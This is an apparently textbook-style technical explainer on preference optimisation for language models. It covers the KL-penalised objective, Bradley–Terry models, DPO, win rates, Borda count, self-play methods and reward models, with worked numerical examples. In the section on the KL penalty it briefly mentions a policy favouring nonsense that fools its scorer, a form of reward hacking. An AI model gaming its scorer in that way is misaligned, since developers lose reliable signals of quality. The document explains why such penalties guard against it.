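# Score-based preference optimisation for sequence models

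## Sequences, scores and the training objective

Score-based preference optimisation is a family of methods for training models that produce sequences, above all language models. The model writes several complete outputs for the same prompt, a scorer attaches a number to each, and a training step makes the higher-scored outputs more likely. The methods differ mainly in what they do with the number: one keeps only the fact that this output beat that one, another uses the size of the gap. The family grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its outputs instead of on examples to copy. These days the judge is often a test suite or another model. (The word "score" has no connection here with the "score function" of diffusion models, which is the gradient of a log density.)

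Almost all of these methods start from the same objective. Its solution can be written in one line, but one term is hard to compute, which explains much of why researchers came to train on pairs.

### Whole outputs and their probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole output is the product of these next-token probabilities:

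$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y is one complete output of T tokens, usually called a sequence or trajectory. The symbol π stands for the model, treated as a probability distribution over its possible outputs for x. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used this product to treat GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as a trainable policy.

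The product of many numbers below one shrinks fast. If each token in a forty-token output has a probability of one half, the whole output has a probability of about one in a trillion. In practice, people therefore add the logarithms of the token probabilities. Training almost always depends on the ratio of the output's current probability to its probability before training began, rather than on the size of the probability itself.

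To sample an output, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The same prompt can therefore give a different output each time. A trajectory can also be the whole run of an agent, meaning a model that acts over many steps with tools or in some environment. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the objective and the solution described below to such runs.

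### A number for one output, or a choice between two

Suppose the prompt asks for a short note to a neighbour who plays loud music at night, and the model writes three versions. Note A is friendly and asks for quiet after eleven. Note B is just as friendly but never mentions a time. Note C threatens to call the police.

A reader can rate each note alone, for example giving A a 3, B a 2 and C a 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Or the reader can compare two notes at a time and choose A over B, A over C and B over C. Each choice produces a preference pair, which records only the winner and the loser.

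Choices can capture preferences that ratings miss. On a coarse scale, a reader may give A and B the same 3 but prefer A without hesitation when seeing them side by side. Ratings otherwise look like the richer data, since anyone can turn them into choices, while getting numbers back from choices takes a statistical model and many choices.

Early researchers on human feedback preferred choices to numerical scores for a practical reason. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari player, and asked which was better. In some domains people found this easier than giving numbers, and the comparisons were equally useful for learning what they wanted. Ziegler and colleagues found that people rating text struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and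 that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. Choices are also noisy, however. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four outputs, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Because people disagree, a model of their choices has to be a model of probabilities. The standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that every output has a score r(x, y) and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference:

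$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the neighbour notes have true Bradley–Terry scores of 3, 2 and 0, A beats B 73% of the time and C 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare these scores with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

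Researchers mostly use the model to infer scores from a large set of choices, by finding the scores that make those choices most probable. This is how they train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score.

The scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to the scores of all three notes changes none of the probabilities, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether the notes were all good or all bad. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted their learned rewards to a mean of zero, as did Ziegler and colleagues. The scale of the scores does affect the probabilities. Doubling every score raises A's chance of beating B from 73% to 88%, so a gap in Bradley–Terry scores makes a definite prediction about how consistently people will choose. The gap between a 3 and a 2 on a rating form need not match that prediction. Raters also make mistakes however wide the gap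 is, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that they chose at random, with equal odds, one time in ten. With that correction, A's chance of beating C drops from 95% to about 91%.

### Expected score minus a penalty

With a score in hand, the obvious plan is to train the policy to make the expected score as high as possible. The trouble is that the best policy by that standard puts all its probability on whichever output scores highest, including any nonsense that happens to fool the scorer. The usual remedy subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference policy, the fixed model from which training starts:

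$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own outputs. The second is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the same outputs. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy moves away from the reference. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

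Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the outputs, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks it was also part of the goal, since they asked raters only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The objective is now used beyond that setting. Fan (2026) notes in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that the objective is the same whether r comes from human preferences or from a checker that verifies correctness, and that commonly used algorithms only approximate it.

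If the policy is free to be any distribution at all, the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the output's score, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The rescaling constant Z(x), called the partition function, depends on the prompt and the scores of all possible outputs, but is the same for every output to a given prompt.

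The proof is short. Solve the formula for r, put the result back into the objective, and the objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^{*}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the optimal policy is π = π*.

Pretend now that A, B and C are the only notes the model could write, and that the reference policy writes them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time. The optimum for three values of β is then:

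| Note | Score | Reference | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 20% | 26% | 50% | 75% |
| B | 2 | 50% | 53% | 46% | 25% |
| C | 0 | 30% | 21% | 4% | 0.3% |

At β = 5 the best policy still produces B twice as often as A, although A has the higher score, so a trained policy's probabilities do not rank outputs by score. The ratios of those probabilities to the reference probabilities do. In every column, A has gained the most relative to the reference and C has lost the most. The penalty for moving away from the reference can also exceed the gain in score. At β = 1, a policy that always produces A has a score of 3 and a penalty of 1.61, for a total of 1.39. The untrained reference policy has a higher total, with a score of 1.6 and no penalty.

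Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence. This makes it easy to see that an output with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its score, and that an output with a very small probability needs a very large score to become likely.

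### From the optimum to a loss on pairs

The formula is exact, but nobody can evaluate it for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible output. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues generated continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10¹¹² possible outputs. In an experiment with a known score, they estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them, but this was feasible only when the policy had to stay fairly close to the reference.

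Reinforcement learning does not need Z(x). It repeatedly samples outputs from the current policy, scores them, and raises or lowers their probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million continuations this way and still fell clearly short of the estimated optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both the sum and the sampling. Their method, DPO, begins by taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the score:

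$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one. For the neighbour notes at β = 1, the implicit rewards are 0.92, −0.08 and −2.08, and β log Z(x) is 2.08. Adding β log Z(x) to each implicit reward gives the original scores of 3, 2 and 0.

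Now compare two outputs for the same prompt. Both carry the same β log Z(x), so it vanishes when one subtracts the second score from the first:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

A difference of scores is the only thing the Bradley–Terry model asks for. Put the right-hand side into it, write the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π*, and maximise the probability of the choices people actually made. With y_w for the winner of each pair and y_l for the loser, the result is the DPO loss:

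$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l\big),\qquad \hat r_w=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\big]$$

Here r̂_w is the winner's implicit reward under the policy in training, and r̂_l is the same quantity for the loser. The training objective uses only sequence probabilities that the two models can compute directly. Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert writes the core of the objective in four lines of code.

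Each training step raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, in proportion to σ(implicit reward of the loser minus implicit reward of the winner). At the start the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is one half. It rises towards one for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and falls towards zero for pairs that it already separates well. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, it can go down even while the winner's probability falls, as long as the loser's falls faster. Lambert lists this among the method's known weaknesses, and sees DPO today as a way to get a solid model but not the best one. Developers still use it, and the training of Olmo 3, an open model from late 2025, included a DPO stage.

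Pairs were common before 2023 because people find them easier to give. The cancellation of Z(x) gave developers a second reason to use them, since the simple loss needs a pair regardless of who or what does the judging. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) explain in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that methods that fit a policy to the closed-form optimum have relied on differences between two outputs because Z(x) was intractable, and that training on one scored output at a time takes extra work to determine Z(x). According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, almost everyone now trains on pairs marked "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps any ratings separately, even though the pairwise comparison is "a convention, not a law".

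Preference pairs are often made from scores that already exist. UltraFeedback, the first prominent open dataset of machine-made preferences, pairs high-rated outputs with low-rated ones. Programs can likewise be scored by the share of tests they pass, and the higher-scoring program counted as the winner. If every output already has a score, what do we gain or lose by turning scores into wins and losses?

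Besides being convenient, pairs are unaffected by some scoring errors. If a scorer marks every answer to a prompt two points too low, both outputs in a pair carry the same error, so the preference between them doesn't change. Stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change it either, provided the scores keep their order.

Reducing the neighbour notes' scores to preferences discards information. "A beat B" and "A beat C" become records of the same kind, although one gap is three times the other. The absolute level disappears too, so the loss pushes B down even if A and B are both far better than what the model writes now, which Matrenok and colleagues object to. The labels cause a less obvious problem. DPO recovers the gap of 1 between A and B only if the labels are noisy in the Bradley–Terry proportion, with B winning 27% of the time. If the scorer always labels A the winner, the loss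 keeps falling as the margin between the two notes grows without limit, and the policy gets no signal that A was only slightly better.

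## When scores and win rates give the same ranking

If a scorer gives every output a number, the output with the higher number wins each comparison. Ranking the outputs to a single prompt by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by win rate. The two rankings can differ when we average over all of a policy's outputs, or when we start from comparisons that no set of scores could produce.

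### From a score to a win rate

Take a group of G outputs for one prompt, with no tied scores, and let each output meet every other. The win rate of output i is the number of outputs it beats divided by G − 1:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big[r_i>r_j\big]$$

The neighbour notes, with scores of 3, 2 and 0, have win rates of 1, ½ and 0. The order always survives, because an output beats everything that a lower-scored output beats, and beats that output too. The gaps disappear. Raise note A's score from 3 to 300 and the win rates stay as they were. In any group of eight without ties, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whatever the scores. (If two outputs do tie, the usual convention gives each half a win.)

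If a noisy judge chooses between the notes with Bradley–Terry probabilities, A wins 84% of its comparisons on average, B 57% and C 8%. The order is the same again, but the win rates now reflect some of the gaps between the scores, with C far behind A and B.

The opponents can also be samples from the reference policy instead of other members of the group. Matrenok and colleagues, who use the result as a training target, define the quantile reward of an output as the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher:

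$$q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\,\big]$$

If ties never happen, the quantile of y equals its win rate against the reference policy, because both are the chance that y beats a random output of that policy. Ties make the two differ. For example, the reference policy writes note B half the time and note C, which scores lower, 30% of the time. B's quantile is therefore 0.8, but its win rate is 0.55 if ties with other copies of B count as half-wins.

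For outputs of the reference policy itself, again assuming no ties, the quantile is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an output has a one-in-ten chance of landing in the bottom tenth. This puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, which is often convenient. But a prompt whose outputs are nearly identical then gets the same full spread as one whose outputs differ greatly. If the tiny differences on the first prompt are scoring noise, the quantile magnifies them.

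### Comparing whole policies

Suppose a baseline policy always produces outputs that score 5. A second policy scores 6 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The second policy wins 70% of comparisons with the baseline, but its mean score is lower, at 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2, so win rate and mean score give opposite rankings.

Against this baseline, the win rate counts every score above 5 as one and every score below 5 as zero, regardless of the margin. The mean does depend on the margin, so it changes with the exact score given to the bad outputs. If they scored 3 instead of 0, the order of the scores would stay the same, but the mean would rise to 5.1 and the two criteria would give the same ranking.

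Win rates between policies can form a cycle even when a single fixed score ranks every output. For example, suppose a baseline always scores 5, a second policy scores 6 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, and a third scores 7 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.6. The second policy beats the baseline 70% of the time, and the baseline beats the third 60% of the time. But the third beats the second 58% of the time, because its 7 beats either score and its 1 beats a 0. Nontransitive dice work the same way. Mean scores cannot form a cycle, and here they rank the baseline first at 5, the second policy next at 4.2 and the third last at 3.4.

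The mean is the right criterion when the score measures a quantity worth adding up, such as money saved or the share of tests passed, and roughly reflects how bad a failure is. An agent can have a 70% win rate and still wreck the project in three runs out of ten, so the win rate alone is not a good reason to choose it. The win rate makes more sense when only the order of the scores is meaningful, as with many rating forms, or when the goal is to predict which of two systems people will pick more often.

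Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same policy maximises both mean score and win rate. This policy always produces the highest-scoring output, and Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that it maximises the win rate against every possible opponent. The choice of criterion still matters in practice because real policies are imperfect and a KL penalty deliberately keeps them away from this optimum.

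### Preferences that no score can reproduce

So far we have started with a score. Now suppose we have only comparisons, and look for scores that would explain them. Three readers rank three summaries, X, Y and Z. The first reader's order is X, Y, Z, the second's is Y, Z, X, and the third's is Z, X, Y. Each reader is consistent, yet two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X.

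No score can reproduce these majorities, because it would need r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X). If we fit a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled choices, the best fit gives all three summaries the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one on each. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) argues that we should expect pooled data like this, because the preferences of a large population are probably inconsistent even if each rater's preferences are consistent.

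The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when there is no cycle, because it fixes the size of every win rate as well as its direction. As Zhang and Ranganath point out, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the model requires A to beat C about 78% of the time. If A actually beat C 65% of the time, the ranking would still be A, B, C, but no Bradley–Terry scores would fit all three win rates.

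*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports how often cycles occurred when two language models judged the outputs of various systems on the AlpacaEval instructions, a standard test set for chat models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4% and 8% of instructions produced inconsistent preferences among three systems, with the most when the systems were close in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23% in every case. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so most of the weaker model's cycles probably reflect an inability to tell the outputs apart. Some of the inconsistency came from position bias, the tendency to favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt. When the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged over all the instructions, they found no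 outright cycle among 20 whole systems. With a good judge, then, cycles occur in a minority of cases, and some of those are judging errors that a policy should not learn.

### What a fitted score measures when raters disagree

Developers fit scores to pooled comparisons all the time, whether or not a single score could explain them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what these scores measure. They consider any "hidden context" that affects people's choices but that the reward model never sees, such as who the rater was or what the instructions asked for. Their main theorem is that the fitted Bradley–Terry scores put the outputs in the order of their Borda count, which is the average probability that an output beats the others. (Borda count is also an old voting rule, in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that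 a voter ranks lower.)

The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. If the data contain every pair equally often, maximising the likelihood makes each output's predicted wins equal to its observed wins:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat r(a)-\hat r(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count of output a, up to a constant factor, and the left-hand side increases with the fitted score of a. So the output with the most wins overall gets the highest score, regardless of which outputs it beat.

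This time, three of five raters rank the summaries X, Y, Z, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. X beats each of Y and Z 60% of the time, so it wins a majority against both. Y beats Z every time. The Borda counts are 0.6 for X, 0.7 for Y and 0.2 for Z, and the fitted scores are about 1.24, 1.55 and 0.

| Comparison | Observed | Predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| X beats Y | 60% | 42% |
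| X beats Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y beats Z | 100% | 82% |

A policy trained on these scores learns to favour Y over X, although most raters choose X over Y. This isn't obviously a mistake, because two raters rank X last and none rank Y last. But a developer who believes the score reflects what most people prefer is wrong about what the policy has learned.

The result also depends on the mix of outputs in the data. Summary Y leads because it easily beats Z. If Z makes up less than a fifth of the sampled outputs, those wins become too rare and X gets the higher score, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that DPO's implicit reward follows Borda count in the same way, and give an example where raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.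 The effect remains even with infinite data.

Borda count can also rank options differently from average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. If one student in five gains 10 units from hearing about it and the other four each lose 1 unit to the distraction, the average gain is 1.2 units per student. Yet 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out, and the fitted score for mentioning it is 1.39 lower than for leaving it out.

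They also explain the example by proving that an output's Borda count equals its quantile on each rater's own scale, averaged over the raters. The earlier calculation used the same kind of quantile, but took it over the reference policy's samples instead of all the candidate outputs. A student who desperately needs the grant and one who is mildly bored by it each contribute a number between 0 and 1. This protects the result against raters who exaggerate, but it also ignores real differences in how much raters have at stake.

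Fitted scores and average utility rank outputs in the same order if raters differ only by random noise around a common average and the noise is distributed the same way for every output. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore fairly harmless, but disagreement concentrated on particular outputs can make the two rankings differ. One experiment tested the second kind of disagreement with a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Reward models then scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful response higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for a model trained on both kinds of choice. Estimating a range of scores for each output and using the low end reduced the 25% to 13%, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness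 by two percentage points.

### The case for win rates

A fitted score can misrepresent the comparisons, so one alternative is to drop it and work with win rates directly. Zhang and Ranganath give the most general argument for doing so. They prove that win rates are the only way to evaluate a model based on preference data alone.

The proof has two premises. Consider first a single prompt, a model that always gives the same answer, and an opponent that always gives the same answer. In this case, the evaluation must be an increasing function h of the probability that the model's answer wins. The other premise is that evaluations must average. A model that gives one answer half the time and another answer half the time must receive the average of the two evaluations, and the same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents. Every real model is a mixture of the simple cases,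 so the evaluation has to be

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\;h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)$$

where π₀ is the opponent. With h(p) = p this is the ordinary win rate. The theorem excludes some popular measures, such as how often a model gives the better output of a stored pair the higher probability, because the model may hardly ever write either of them.

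The paper's subtitle, "Everything should be understood through win rate", suggests more than the theorem proves, because the theorem does not fix h. If h is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the formula becomes the policy's mean score minus the opponent's, since the log-odds of winning under the Bradley–Terry model are the difference in scores. The mean score is then one of the permitted win rates. For example, with a Bradley–Terry judge, the policy that scores 6 or 0 has an ordinary win rate of 51% against the baseline of 5, which makes it slightly better than the baseline, but its average log-odds are −0.8, which makes it worse. Both measures satisfy the premises. The averaging premise also rules out judging a policy by its worst outputs, which a cautious developer might want to do. The theorem does not apply to scores that come from a source other than comparisons, such as a test suite.

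Zhang and Ranganath also trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several versions of the objective, varying the strength of the KL penalty, the source of the preference probabilities and h. No choice of h was consistently best. How far training reduced the loss predicted the final win rate better than any of these choices did, and reinforcement learning achieved win rates well below those of its theoretical optimum. So at that scale, optimisation difficulties mattered more than the exact criterion.

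Swamy and colleagues start from cycles. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, any policy that settles on one summary loses to some other policy most of the time. A policy that produces each of them a third of the time loses to nobody on average. Such a policy is a minimax winner, the policy whose win rate against its toughest opponent is as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi'}\,P(y\succ y'\mid x)$$

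A minimax winner always exists, and it wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent. In the example with five raters, the minimax winner is the policy that always writes X, because X beats both alternatives, but the fitted score is highest for Y.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the formula requires training only one model, because the game is the same for both players. This avoids training two models against each other, which tends to be unstable. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), samples several trajectories from the current policy, has a judge compare them, and rewards each trajectory with its share of wins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on these rewards. The method needs no reward model, and the win rates change as the policy does.

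In one experiment, the researchers combined three populations whose pooled preferences formed a cycle over three options. SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a method that kept refitting a reward model typically settled on a single option. When the preferences came from a real reward, SPO did as well as the reward model or better. When the researchers flipped some of the judgements at random, SPO matched the reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others, because a reward model averages out noise that SPO passes on to the policy. All the experiments used toy problems or simulated control tasks, not language models. The convergence proof applies to the average of all the policies visited during training, not to the last one. In a task where a simulated robot's preferred position was always a little further round a circle, the policy kept going round.

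Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, brought the idea to language models with a method they call SPPO. In each round it aims for a new policy that multiplies the old probabilities by a factor that depends on the win rate:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big)$$

Here P(y ≻ π_t) is the chance that y beats a random output of the current policy, and η sets the step size. This has the same form as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with the current policy as the reference, the win rate as the score and η in place of 1/β. It therefore has the same awkward partition function. Instead of cancelling it as DPO does, SPPO replaces its logarithm with η/2, which is correct if every comparison is a coin toss that always comes down firmly on one side, and only approximate otherwise.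 That leaves a squared loss on single outputs:

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\big(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

The estimate P̂ comes from comparing each of K samples with all K of them, including itself. If there is one sample each of notes A, B and C, the judge always prefers the higher-scoring note, and a note compared with itself counts as a tie, the estimates are 0.83, 0.5 and 0.17. At η = 1, the loss is designed to multiply A's probability by 1.40, leave B's unchanged and multiply C's by 0.72. SPPO gives every output its own target, so it is meant to raise a winner's probability, which DPO does not ensure.

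Wu and colleagues used 60,000 prompts and a small preference model as the judge to raise Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 by more than 11 percentage points, to 28.5%. They also report better results than with repeated rounds of DPO. Their main measure was again a win rate against a single opponent, judged by a language model.

These methods need a judge that compares outputs. A model that reads both outputs together can represent a cycle, but it has to read every pair. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this with a general preference model that reads each output once and turns it into a vector. In the simplest version, output i becomes a pair of numbers (a_i, b_i), and the log-odds that i beats j are

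$$s(i\succ j)=a_i b_j-b_i a_j$$

Swapping i and j flips the sign of the score, as it should. If the second number in every vector is 1, the formula reduces to a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley–Terry model. But three vectors of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle, in which each output beats the next about 70% of the time. Vectors with more dimensions can represent more complicated patterns. On data built to contain cycles, the model was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing.

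The gains on ordinary data are much smaller. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for vectors of any fixed length, there are some cycles for which no output can beat every member. Their model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so that a very good output can simply have a high score. On RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a model to pick the best of four answers, the 2-billion-parameter version was right 57.6% of the time, against 55.9% for Bradley–Terry at the same size. With 8 billion parameters the figures were 71.0% and 70.1%, and the earlier general preference model did no better than Bradley–Terry. Few cycles can arise in a benchmark where some answers are right and others wrong, so this is not a strong test of the cyclic part, but the results do suggest that a single score captures most of what such benchmarks measure.

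### Opponents, cost and magnitude

A policy's win rate depends on its opponent. The policy that scores 6 or 0 wins 70% of the time against a baseline of 5 and never against a baseline of 6.5. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much this matters when ranking whole models. They compared 22 models with one another on 750 prompts, then checked how well they could recover the full ranking from comparisons with just one of them, the anchor. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 means an identical order) ranged from 0.96 with a middling model as the anchor to 0.82 with the strongest model, o3. On about 500 of the prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts could not help rank the others. Very weak anchors had the opposite problem.

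Xu and colleagues found that changing the baseline also changed the ranking of models on AlpacaEval. They addressed this by comparing every pair of models and converting the win rates into Bradley–Terry scores, which brought the ranking closer to that of human voters.

A policy's average win rate against its own samples is one half by definition, before and after training, so it can't show whether the policy has improved.

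Win rates require more judgements than scores only if the judge compares outputs in pairs. Eight outputs need 8 scores or 28 comparisons, and 64 outputs need 64 scores or 2,016 comparisons. If scores already exist, sorting them gives the win rates without further judging. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that their approach must sample at least two outputs per prompt to assign any reward, whereas a reward model can score a single output. General preference models reduce the work by processing each output only once. Xu and colleagues reduce it by matching a new model with opponents of similar strength, so the number of matches needed to place it on a leaderboard grows only with the logarithm of the leaderboard's length.

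Win rates also discard the size of each win, which is harder to repair. This is partly a problem because comparisons then need more prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that detecting a small difference between two models takes about 1,140 prompts if the analysis uses only the judge's wins, losses and ties, and about 930 if it also uses whether a win was clear or slight.

The larger loss appears when raters care to different degrees, as in the Pell Grant example. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a number on it. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and chooses between two outputs with Bradley–Terry probabilities, σ(s × difference in utility), where s measures how reliably users pick what they prefer. The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that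 the method delivers, in the worst case. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

At s = 5 this is about 2.5, so for some populations any method that learns from comparisons achieves at most 40% of the achievable utility.

Within that limit, win rates do better than fitted scores. The minimax winner essentially attains the bound, even when a KL limit keeps the policy near the reference. RLHF with a fitted Bradley–Terry score has at least about twice the distortion without a KL limit, and its distortion can grow exponentially in s with one. These are worst cases over all possible populations, and typical losses may be far smaller. But information about magnitude is lost when people compare outputs instead of rating them, and no later treatment of the wins can recover it. Numerical ratings avoid this loss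 if people can give them reliably. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an ordinary least-squares fit to each rater's utilities recovers the average utility, even when the raters disagree.

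## How a complete sequence gets its score

A training run can produce millions of outputs, far more than people could rate, so the scores usually come from software. Some scores only rank the outputs for one prompt. With others, the difference between two scores also shows how much better one output is, and a few can be compared across prompts.

| Scorer | What goes in | What comes out | What a gap means |
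|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to pairs | Prompt and one output | Any number | Log-odds that people choose the higher-scored output |
| Reward model fitted to ratings | Prompt and one output | A number on the rating scale | Difference in predicted rating |
| Ordinal probabilistic reward model | Prompt and one output | A probability for each rating | Difference in average rating, learned mostly from wins and losses |
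| Language-model judge | Prompt, instructions, one or two outputs | A rating or a choice | Difference on the judge's own scale; a choice has no gap |
| Test suite | A program or an agent's final code | Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed | Difference in tests passed |
| The model's own log-likelihood | Prompt and one output | A number below zero | Log of the ratio of two probabilities |

### Reward models fitted to pairs

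A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers add a layer that returns a single number, then train the network on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Adding a constant to every score still changes nothing, and the constant can even be different for every prompt. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so c(x) cancels:

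$$r'(x,y_w)-r'(x,y_l)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

Suppose one reward model scores the three neighbour notes 3, 2 and 0 and two bread recipes 6 and 5. A second model gives the recipes the same scores but adds 100 to the score of each note. The first model ranks every recipe above every note, and the second does the reverse. Both still pick the same best note and the same best recipe, and they have exactly the same loss, so the training objective doesn't favour either model.

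This is harmless in DPO and in any other method that compares outputs for the same prompt. It matters when a developer sets one quality threshold for all prompts, or filters a large dataset by keeping the highest-scored responses.

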